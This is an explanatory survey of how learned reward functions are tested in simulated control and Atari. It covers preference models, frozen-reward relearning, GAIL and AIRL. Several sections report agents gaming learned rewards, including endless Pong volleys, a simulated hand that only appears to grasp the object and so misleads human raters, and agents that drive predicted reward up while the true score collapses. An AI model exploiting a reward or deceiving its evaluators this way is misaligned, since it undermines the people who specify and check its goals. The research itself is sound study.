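# Stress-testing learned reward functions in simulated control and robotics

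## How a reward is learned, and what it means to test one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error against a numerical score. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment, chooses an action, and gets back a number, the reward, along with the next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the rewards along it add up to the return. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Some tasks are divided into episodes, separate runs that each end and start afresh. For tasks with no natural end, designers usually multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite.

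All this assumes that one number per step can express what a person wants done. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls this assumption the reward hypothesis. It also gives an example of a careless reward, in which a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game.

In continuous control tasks, an agent chooses actions from a range of values, such as those a robot's motors accept, rather than from a list, such as the legal moves in chess. Researchers mostly study these tasks in simulators, and MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a standard one. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, the company Roboti developed MuJoCo, and DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022. The user supplies a file describing bodies, joints and motors, and a stepping function computes the motion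 and contacts and advances the simulated state by one small time interval. To turn the simulation into a task, a designer specifies what the agent observes, its range of actions and a reward.

Researchers have often tested learned rewards on HalfCheetah, a simple simulated running task. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation describes a flat, two-dimensional robot with nine body parts. The agent observes 17 numbers (eight positions and angles, nine velocities) and sets six torques between −1 and 1 at the thighs, shins and feet. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds and never ends early. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, so a cheetah running at 5 metres per second with every motor at full torque receives a reward of 5 − 0.6 = 4.4.

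Most simulator rewards are formulas like those in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). In that paper, the reward for reaching tasks rises smoothly as the arm nears its target, grasping tasks have one term for approaching the object and another for moving it to its destination, and walking tasks reward forward motion and penalise hard impacts to discourage hopping. These terms all rely on exact positions and velocities, which a simulator provides directly. Nobody knows how to write a comparable formula, as a function of a robot's sensors, for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses those two chores to motivate learning the reward instead. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that a designer fits to human judgements or demonstrations and then uses as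 the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Three sources of a reward model

Designers have fitted reward models to comparisons between short clips of behaviour, to demonstrations of the task, and to examples of successful outcomes.

Comparisons ask least of the person. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, a rater watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The fitting procedure treats each pick as evidence about a hidden reward $\hat r$ that accrues at every step of the clip, and it links the two through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests that works much like chess ratings:

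$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, σ¹ ≻ σ² means the rater prefers the first, and each sum runs over the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ of one clip. The probability that the rater prefers the first clip depends only on the difference between the sums. It is 0.5 when the sums are equal, 0.73 when the first clip's sum is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3.

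Fitting means adjusting $\hat r$ until these probabilities agree with the raters' answers as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \mu(1)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)$$

where μ(1) is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 if the rater chose the second, and one half for a tie, μ(2) is the remainder, and the minus sign applies to both terms. A model that had given the chosen clip a probability of 0.73 pays −log 0.73 = 0.31 for that pair. Had it given the chosen clip 0.27, it would pay 1.31. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people slip at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better.

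Now add a constant c to the reward at every step. A clip of k steps gains kc in total, so each exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula picks up the same factor, which cancels. Writing $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the summed rewards of the two clips:

$$\frac{e^{kc}e^{R_1}}{e^{kc}e^{R_1}+e^{kc}e^{R_2}}=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine c, however many there are. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the reward model's output to a mean of zero before training a policy on it.

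Whether the lost constant c matters depends on the task. If a run never ends, c raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1−γ), and changes no decision. If the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends, c can change which policy is best. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 is added to every step, the agent earns +1 per step and the best policy is to stay inside forever, yet comparisons between equal-length clips from inside the maze are unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves the general point for tasks that stop on success or failure. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their robot tasks for a related reason. An episode that stops when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task, whatever the labels contain, so they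 replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. HalfCheetah avoids both problems because its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

Demonstrations are logs of the states and actions of an expert, typically a person operating the robot or an existing controller. Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to these logs, without a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy copies the expert's turn at a given junction but has no data for junctions the expert never visited. A learned reward might capture a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which also applies to streets the expert never drove. The difficulty is that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including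 a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.

Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning therefore need a further criterion, and the choice affects what they can guarantee. Apprenticeship learning, a 2004 method that the textbook covers in detail, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the kerb, and looks for a policy whose expected feature totals lie within a small ε of the expert's. If weight vectors are limited to length 1, such a policy earns within ε of the expert's return under any weights, including the true ones. This guarantee covers only the policy. The learned weights may differ from the true ones, and a second robot trained from scratch on them is not guaranteed to do well. The same doubt applies to adversarial imitation, a later family of methods that learns the reward and the policy in competition with each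 other.

A reward can be learned from images or states that show the finished task, without a demonstration of how to do it. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford course notes, Liu describes the usual method, which is to collect successful and unsuccessful states, train a classifier to tell them apart, and use its estimated probability of success, or the logarithm of that probability, as the reward. The classifier can learn to rely on incidental features of the images, and a policy trained against it then finds states that are misclassified as successes. Liu suggests continually adding the states that the current policy visits to the failure examples, because those are the states where the policy will exploit the classifier most.

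Better data rules out some candidate rewards but still leaves more than one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formally identifies which rewards we cannot distinguish using demonstrations and comparisons, and finds that several often fit equally well even with infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the constant in HalfCheetah, but it can cause harm when the data cover only some of the states an agent can reach.

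### A model that passes every comparison

Suppose the state is a single number x, a position on a track from 0 to 10, and the true reward is −|x − 1|, so the agent should go to x = 1 and stay there. Suppose also that labelling happened early in training, while the agent was still near its starting point at 0, so every labelled state has x ≤ 1. These states are the reward model's training distribution, and the fitted model is "reward = x".

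| Position x | True reward, −\|x − 1\| | Model's reward, x | In the labelled data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | no |
| 10 | −9 | 10 | no |

If each clip is a single state, the reward gap between 0.8 and 0.2 is −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6 under the true reward and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under the model, so both give 0.8 a probability of 0.65 of winning the comparison. The gaps match for every pair in the labelled region, because for x up to 1 the true reward equals x − 1 and the model differs from it by a constant. The two functions therefore have the same cross-entropy loss on the training data and on any new comparisons drawn from that region. A validation set drawn from it, the usual safeguard in machine learning, would show the model fitting as well as the true reward.

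But the model's optimum is x = 10, where the true reward is −9. Regret is the ground-truth return that a policy loses compared with the best available policy, and here it is 9 for every step the agent spends at x = 10. As Liu puts it, "rewards are optimized, not just predicted." Ordinary prediction errors occur within the range of the test data, but an optimiser moves the agent towards whatever the model rates highest, which here is outside the region where anyone checked the model.

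More comparisons between 0 and 1 would not help, because the true reward and a function that stays flat at 1 for every x above 1 also fit the labels perfectly. Which function a neural network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and regularisation, which are unrelated to what the raters wanted. A single comparison outside that range would help far more. If the agent reached x = 2 and a rater compared that state with x = 1, the model would assign a probability of 0.73 to the rater preferring 2. The rater would most likely choose 1, and the next round of fitting would start to bend the curve down.

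### Why simulated control suits the tests

Nobody could have filled in the second column of that table for a real kitchen. Someone who uses a learned reward to train a robot to tidy a kitchen table can judge by watching whether the table looks tidy, but cannot calculate the robot's regret, because that requires the true reward, which nobody could write down. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues could score an agent by its return when a known reward had generated the preferences, but for novel behaviours they could only show videos and ask how well the agent had met the goal.

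In simulated control, experimenters can score a test of a learned reward numerically because the simulator defines a ground-truth reward, such as HalfCheetah's speed minus effort. The experimenter hides this reward from the agent, and a program uses it to generate synthetic labels, which stand in for a person's preference labels. The agent trains only on the reward model fitted to those labels, and the experimenter then scores it with the ground-truth reward. The experimenter can repeat the test across random seeds and compare the results with those of an agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward. This comparison shows whether a bad score comes from the learned reward or from a task too hard for the algorithm.

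The labels can be made in two ways, which test slightly different things. The program that Christiano and colleagues used always picked the clip with the higher ground-truth reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) drew labels at random with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the ground-truth reward, so the clip with the lower reward sometimes wins. With these labels, the model's assumption about its labeller is exactly right. Real people fit that assumption less well, so the test conditions are favourable, and a reward model's failure under them is more informative than its success.

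Simulation also has drawbacks. McKinney and colleagues note as a limitation of their work that HalfCheetah's reward is close to a linear function of the agent's observations and actions, and it's hard to be sure that failures on such a simple reward have the same cause as failures on a complicated one. The ground-truth reward can also include things that no rater could judge. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robot tasks because torques are invisible in a video. Sometimes the reward depends on something missing from the model's inputs. To rule out missing information as a cause of failure, McKinney and colleagues used a version of HalfCheetah that adds the robot's horizontal position to the observations, so that the reward model could in principle compute the ground-truth reward exactly.

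### Three ways to attack a reward model

One test of a learned reward is to freeze the finished model and train a relearner on it, which is a new agent with random initial weights. In most reward learning from comparisons, an agent called the sampler is trained alongside the reward model, and people or programs label clips of its behaviour. When the sampler drifts towards something the model overrates, clips of that behaviour can be labelled and the model can improve. A frozen model receives no further labels or updates. If the sampler did well on the ground-truth reward and the relearner does badly, the result is a relearning failure. On the track, a sampler whose training happened to stop near x = 1 would look excellent, but a relearner trained on the frozen model "reward = x" would pass through x = 1 on its way to 10, and its ground-truth reward would rise and then fall. McKinney and colleagues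 argue that a model which works only for its own sampler can hardly be called a reward function, and that the method amounts to learning a policy with the reward as a training aid. This is a problem only if someone wants more than the sampler's policy, such as an engineer who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different network, and such reuse is a large part of the point of having a reward.

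A learned reward can also be tested by searching for trajectories with high predicted reward. Training a new agent takes a lot of compute and reveals only the mistakes that agent happens to find. A search instead looks for states or action sequences that maximise the model's output, then checks them against the ground-truth reward. Finding x = 10 on the track takes one line of arithmetic, but HalfCheetah requires a search over thousands of torque values. The target is a reward delusion, a spuriously high predicted reward in a region the training data did not cover. McKinney and colleagues found that neural-network reward models produce these delusions, and that the dangerous ones score higher than anything inside the training distribution, because they can draw an optimal policy away from good behaviour. A high score counts against the model only if an agent can reach it, so the search has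 to respect the physics. An optimiser free to choose all 17 of HalfCheetah's observed numbers could settle on an impossible pose, such as one with a leg through the floor.

One attack is to perturb the reward model's inputs, which may be joint angles, camera images or sometimes a written instruction. An experimenter can add noise to the sensors, move the camera or recolour the table without changing what matters about the behaviour, so the predicted reward should hardly change. If it changes a lot, the model depends on something other than the task. This attack takes the least work of the three, since it needs no new agent, and it suits models that work from images, where Liu warns that a large classifier can become overconfident about visual artefacts. It would miss the fault on the track, because a sensor error of 0.1 changes the output of "reward = x" by 0.1, exactly as much as it changes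 the true reward. The model would pass the test and still send the agent to the wrong end.

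## 2017 to 2018: Freezing the reward model and training on it

Christiano and colleagues, a team from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to show that a few hundred to a few thousand human comparisons could train a large neural-network agent. Their frozen-reward experiment was one of several checks on which parts of the system mattered, not an attempt to attack learned rewards. They stopped collecting labels after the start of training, and the agents did badly. A year later, three of the same researchers worked on a harder version of the test, which used reward models that had already trained successful agents.

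### The 2017 system, step by step

The system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward. Because the reward model keeps changing during this process, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which had handled changing rewards in earlier work. For the robot tasks they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much one update can change the policy. This algorithm can explore too little when the reward changes, so they tuned a bonus for varied actions.

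The second process chooses which pairs of clips a rater will see. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the labelled pairs, and the system averages their outputs. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the policy's latest behaviour, and each network predicts the chance that the rater will prefer the first clip in each pair. The rater gets the pairs on which the three predictions vary most. If all three networks predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, even though each prediction is as uncertain as possible. If they predicted 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the program would send the pair to the rater. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

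In the third process, the system refits the networks to the comparisons collected so far. It sets aside 1/e (about 37%) of each network's data for validation and adjusts a penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This stops the networks from memorising labels, but it would not catch the fault in the track example.

On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from an untrained policy at the start. The labelling rate then falls in proportion to 2/(2 + T), where T is the number of time steps in millions, so it halves by 2 million steps and drops to a quarter of its initial value by 6 million. This schedule is meant to provide enough labels early to train a decent reward model, while saving some for states that only a better policy will reach.

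### Eight robot tasks and 700 comparisons

The robot tests covered eight MuJoCo tasks. HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Swimmer and Ant must move to the right, Reacher is an arm that must touch a target, and the other two tasks involve balancing a single and a double pendulum. For most tasks, the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had only a sentence or two of instructions (for the cheetah, that it should move right as fast as possible). They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour.

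With 700 labels, the system nearly matched agents trained on the ground-truth reward on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did better because raters were told to prefer a robot standing upright. The human results rest on less evidence, with one run per task compared with an average over five runs for the synthetic results. A member of the team labelled Cheetah and Reacher.

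With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the ground-truth reward, even though the labels contain strictly less information. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward. One peer reviewer found this kind of explanation unsatisfying. Another suspected that preferences reflect something closer to the long-run value of a state than its immediate reward, and asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. If the second reviewer was right, a good score for the agent is weak evidence that the system has recovered the reward.

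### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues then ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time. On the robot tasks, each variant had 700 synthetic labels and five runs. Comparing single time steps instead of clips would have needed far more comparisons for the same result. Fitting the model to each clip's true total reward, instead of to comparisons, worked much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. Other variants dropped the ensemble, the weight penalty or the selection of pairs by disagreement.

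For the remaining variant, the team gathered all the labels at the beginning of training. They plotted a learning curve for each task and described the result as "poor performance". They attributed this to a shift in the occupancy distribution, the share of time a policy spends in each state, as the policy improves. The initial labels cover the states that an early policy reaches, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises this part can behave in bizarre ways.

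*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already warned that a learned reward over many dimensions may be open to exploitation if it is pathologically high along just one of them. The robot reward models were likely to produce such values because they used piecewise linear units. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, networks built from these units extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the predicted reward heads towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. On HalfCheetah, linear extrapolation happens to be correct for speed. But the model also has slopes for the other inputs, and a slope too small to matter at the joint angles and velocities of an unskilled policy can dominate at those of a policy that runs fast.

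The team also tested the system on seven Atari games, including the table-tennis game Pong. Pong agents trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. An untrained player misses almost every ball, so clips of its play contain many lost points and very few won ones. Comparing such clips would teach a model that losing a point is bad but very little about winning one. Returning the ball forever is optimal under a reward that only penalizes lost points, but it yields a true score of 0. Agents that received labels throughout training finished about 20 points ahead of their opponent.

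*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, describes the danger slightly differently. In this account, the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has no feedback. If an estimate is too high, which is a reward delusion, it draws the agent towards those situations. On the first account, the Pong model may have lacked a reward for scoring without having any delusion.

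### The hand in front of the camera

Human labels can also mislead a reward model when people keep providing them during training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot whose task was to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object in the video.

A camera image records the direction of each point in a scene but not its distance. A hand hovering in front of a ball, on the line between the ball and the lens, therefore covers nearly the same part of the picture as a hand around the ball. The main remaining clue is the hand's size. If the ball is a metre from the camera and the hand is 5 centimetres nearer, the hand looks only about 5% larger than it would at the ball's distance (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05), which a rater could easily miss in a clip of one or two seconds.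 The raters preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, the reward model fitted those preferences, and reinforcement learning produced more of that behaviour, without any part of the system having to aim at fooling the raters.

OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could estimate depth. Collecting more comparisons of the original videos would have reinforced the error, because the reward model was already predicting the raters' judgments correctly. Synthetic labels cannot reproduce this failure, because they are computed from the simulator's reward rather than from the video. The ablations all used synthetic labels, so they did not test for it.

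### Nine Atari games and a frozen model

The 2017 ablation froze a reward model that had seen only behavior from early in training, whereas *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) froze models that had received a full course of labels. The 2018 paper used nine Atari games. Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest came from the earlier work. The paper added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore, which makes it very hard for an agent to do well in them without demonstrations.

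The agent starts by imitating recordings of an expert game tester. It then trains with a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward model stays fixed while the agent plays 100,000 steps, and is then refit to all the labels so far. This cycle repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps. The full schedule has 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over training at a falling rate. Each label compares two clips of 25 steps, so feedback covers at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience. Most runs used synthetic labels computed from the game score. Some runs added automatic labels that ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent's early play.

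Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game, with no further labelling or refitting, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The table gives the average score in the expert's recordings, the score of an agent that had the same recordings and trained on the game score itself, and the score from joint training with the full schedule and automatic labels. The last column compares the new agent with joint training.

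| Game | Expert's average score | Agent trained on the game score | Agent trained jointly with a reward model | New agent on the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 | not significantly better |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 | not significantly better |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 | not significantly better |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 | much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 | much worse |
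| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 | not significantly better |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 | much worse |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 | not significantly better |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 | not significantly better |

The new agents should have had the easier job, because they trained on the finished reward model from the first step, while the original agents trained on one that started out poor and changed 500 times. Yet the new agents did not do significantly better in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, their predicted return rose dramatically while their game score plummeted. They were maximising the reward model very successfully, which rules out a failure to explore these difficult games as the explanation, because that would have kept the predicted return low as well.

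Hero is the most instructive of the three games because its learned reward and game score lined up well over stretches of 1,000 steps when Ibarz and colleagues plotted them for the policy and reward model from the most successful run. A reward model can therefore agree with the true reward on the play of the policy trained alongside it and still lead a new agent to play terribly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces plots of this kind and counts Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge among the poorly aligned games.

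Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to information that comparisons leave out. In games with sparse rewards, most pairs of clips contain no points, so they are ties and the model learns little from them. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A pair worth 10 and 11 points gets the same label as a pair worth 10 and 100, so the model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to link these scores through intermediate ones. The learned reward also matches the true reward less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, which matters in games where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

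A made-up case shows how an agent can exploit a reward model that mistimes reward. Suppose the game gives 1 point for picking up a key after a five-step approach. One reward model assigns 1 to the final step, and another assigns 0.2 to each of the five. Any clip that contains the whole approach has the same total under both models, so the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on totals, can't distinguish them. Clips that contain only part of the approach could, but they may be rare. Under the second model, an agent can step back and forth near the key without ever taking it, collecting 0.2 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ibarz and colleagues used, doing this forever gives a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, compared with at most 1 for finishing the approach.

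Unlike in continuous control, an Atari agent picks one of 18 joystick actions and sees small greyscale images instead of joint positions and speeds. The three games where performance collapsed are also hard to explore, and two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, have sparse rewards, while HalfCheetah gives a reward at every step. The failures in these games therefore don't imply that a frozen reward model for running would fail too. But the same test works outside video games, since it trains a new agent on a frozen reward model and plots its predicted return against its true return. McKinney and colleagues later ran it on HalfCheetah.

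### The case for keeping the labels coming

Both papers conclude that feedback has to continue during training. Christiano and colleagues write that it should be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback, and infer that a human in the loop prevents it effectively in Atari games. A plausible mechanism is that an exploit makes up a growing share of the policy's behaviour, so it soon appears in the clips, raters mark it down, and refitting the reward model removes the incentive. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* adds that the reward model then keeps adapting to the states the agent actually visits.

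Ibarz and colleagues saw direct evidence of this mechanism during joint training. The game score sometimes dropped while the model's reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the drops were temporary. These episodes look like small versions of the frozen test. The reward model was fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, so the agent could exploit a loophole until later labels closed it. With human raters, new labels arrived only about every 12 rounds, or 1.2 million steps. Joint training still worked despite these gaps and the small number of labels, which is a point in favour of online feedback.

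But the researchers observed the fix only while labels kept coming. The finished reward model had been trained on all 6,800 labels, and in three of the nine games it still had loopholes big enough to ruin a new agent. Feedback had kept one policy away from them, which is why McKinney and colleagues later objected that such a system learns a policy and not a reward. A more direct test would train the new agent on the finished model with labelling resumed. Ibarz and colleagues report no such run, so the claim that feedback would have rescued the new agent in Hero is an extrapolation from the policy that did receive feedback.

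The frozen reward models were almost certainly trained on synthetic labels, not human ones, because they came from the best of several runs and the human-labelled condition had only one run per game. Where people did the labelling throughout training, the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Raters punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. The raters also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. As with the simulated hand, the reward model learned what its raters rewarded, and further labels from the same raters would not have corrected it.

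Even correct labels could leave a fault in the reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed it. Comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game awards for bringing divers to the surface. Even with the full schedule of labels, the agent scored 500, while one trained on the game score reached 12,400.

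Later work found limits to updating the reward model during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran online preference learning in environments chosen because agents exploit their rewards. The true score oscillated, falling when new preferences arrived and recovering in later rounds. In a small grid world where the agent should water tomatoes, the reward model had 1,800 preferences but still rewarded the agent every time it entered a tomato square, while the true reward counts only the first visit. Most of the preference pairs had shown that visiting more tomato squares is better, which is true under both the learned and the true reward. In language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining the reward model on already discovered exploits did not prevent exploitation.

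Another limit of online feedback, noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, is that a rater can mark down an exploit only after the agent has carried it out. In a simulator, the result is a bad episode and a restart. A physical robot could break its own hardware or injure somebody before a rater saw the first clip of the new behaviour. Avoiding that requires a reward model that is already accurate in states the agent has never visited.

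## 2016 to 2020: Rewards learned from demonstrations and examples of success

Demonstrations and pictures of a finished task show a robot what people want before it moves. Several algorithms from this period paired them with the agent's own behaviour, which served as bad examples. The agent's new behaviour went straight into the reward model's training data, without a human rating it. However, a reward learned by contrast with one agent's behaviour may depend on that agent. Some researchers checked for this by training a new agent on the finished reward, with mixed results.

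### An adversarial reward that ends up constant

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) criticized inverse reinforcement learning because many of its algorithms run a full round of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward, even though researchers often judge the result by the policy alone. They asked why anyone who only wants the policy should learn a reward.

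Their method, known as GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator. The other network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action as input and estimates whether they came from the expert or the agent. The agent acts, the discriminator takes a training step on the new data, and the policy takes a step towards behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. This repeats until the agent's behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's.

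GAIL worked well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon trained experts on the simulator's ground-truth reward, then gave GAIL recordings of the experts but not the reward. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

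What is left in the discriminator at the end follows from a short calculation. Let D(s) be the discriminator's probability that state s came from the expert, and leave actions out for simplicity. Let $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the shares of time that the expert and the agent spend in s. The discriminator maximises

$$\sum_s \rho_E(s)\log D(s) + \rho_\pi(s)\log(1-D(s))$$

A sufficiently flexible network can choose D(s) separately for each state. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_E/D = \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and so

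$$D^*(s) = \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_E(s)+\rho_\pi(s)}$$

The agent's reward is −log(1 − D). In a state that the expert visits nine times as often as the agent, D is 0.9 and the reward is 2.30, while in a state that the agent visits nine times as often as the expert, D is 0.1 and the reward is 0.11. These gaps close as the agent improves. When it matches the expert, D is 1/2 and the reward is −log(1/2) = 0.69 in every state that either of them visits.

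A new agent trained on that frozen reward would get 0.693 per step, so in a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode it would collect 693 whether it ran or lay still. If episodes ended when the robot fell, the agent could learn to stay upright but not where to go. In states that neither the expert nor the final policy visits, the formula gives 0/0, so it doesn't determine the network's output.

Freezing the discriminator earlier doesn't help much. Suppose the expert spends 60% of its time in room A and 40% in room B, while the current agent splits its time equally. Then D is 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 in A and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 in B, for rewards of 0.79 and 0.59. These rewards rightly push the current agent slightly towards A. But a new agent that maximised the frozen reward would stay in A all the time, and would resemble the expert less than the old agent.

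None of this is a defect in GAIL as an imitation method, since Ho and Ermon set out to imitate the expert without recovering a reward. They also proved that a reusable reward exists in principle. With unlimited demonstrations and no restriction on the form of the reward, inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward that, combined with a bonus for varied actions, trains an agent to visit states and actions exactly as often as the expert. The next methods tried to recover such a reward while keeping the adversarial training.

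### AIRL and the changed maze

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the discriminator keep something useful by fixing its form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a in state s. The algorithm computes this number from the policy, so only f has to be learned. At convergence D is again 1/2 everywhere, but now this means that $e^f$ equals π, which by then is the expert's policy. So f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability, and it isn't constant. An action the expert takes 90% of the time gets −0.11, and one it takes 10% of the time gets −2.30.

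A new agent could learn from this f in the same environment. But f scores each action by what the expert did in that state, which is the right standard only while the expert's actions still lead to the same states. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows each action.

The difficulty comes from a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. Take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r with

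$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. The best policy stays the same, because the Φ added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, and over a whole run only a term for the starting state survives. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish r from $\hat r$. Trouble starts when the learned reward depends on the action and has absorbed Φ. Suppose that the left door of a room leads to a corridor with Φ = 10 and the right door to a dead end with Φ = 0. With γ = 0.99, the learned reward favours the action "go left" by 9.9. If a builder swaps what lies behind the doors, the reward still favours going left.

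Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits f into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The network h can absorb the Φ terms. After training, the designer discards h and keeps g, which takes only the state as input and so can't reward actions directly. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the dynamics meet a condition they call decomposability. They also proved a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right policy under all dynamics.

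Decomposability links two states if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and requires a chain of such links between all states. Without it, a wrong reward can fit the demonstrations. For example, the demonstrations might come from a robot on a chessboard that must move to an adjoining square at every step, so that black always leads to white and white to black. If the reward is altered by adding 1 on black squares and subtracting 1 on white ones, the changes cancel every two steps, leaving discounting aside. No route gains from them, so the demonstrations fit the altered reward as well as the true one. But a robot that can also stand still will stay on a black square if given the altered reward. If the first robot had been able to stand still, every square would have led both to itself and to its neighbours, and the demonstrations would have ruled out the altered reward.

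Fu and colleagues tested the method by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. On random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and that reward still gave optimal behaviour under new random dynamics. The version that also took actions as input did only slightly better than acting at random.

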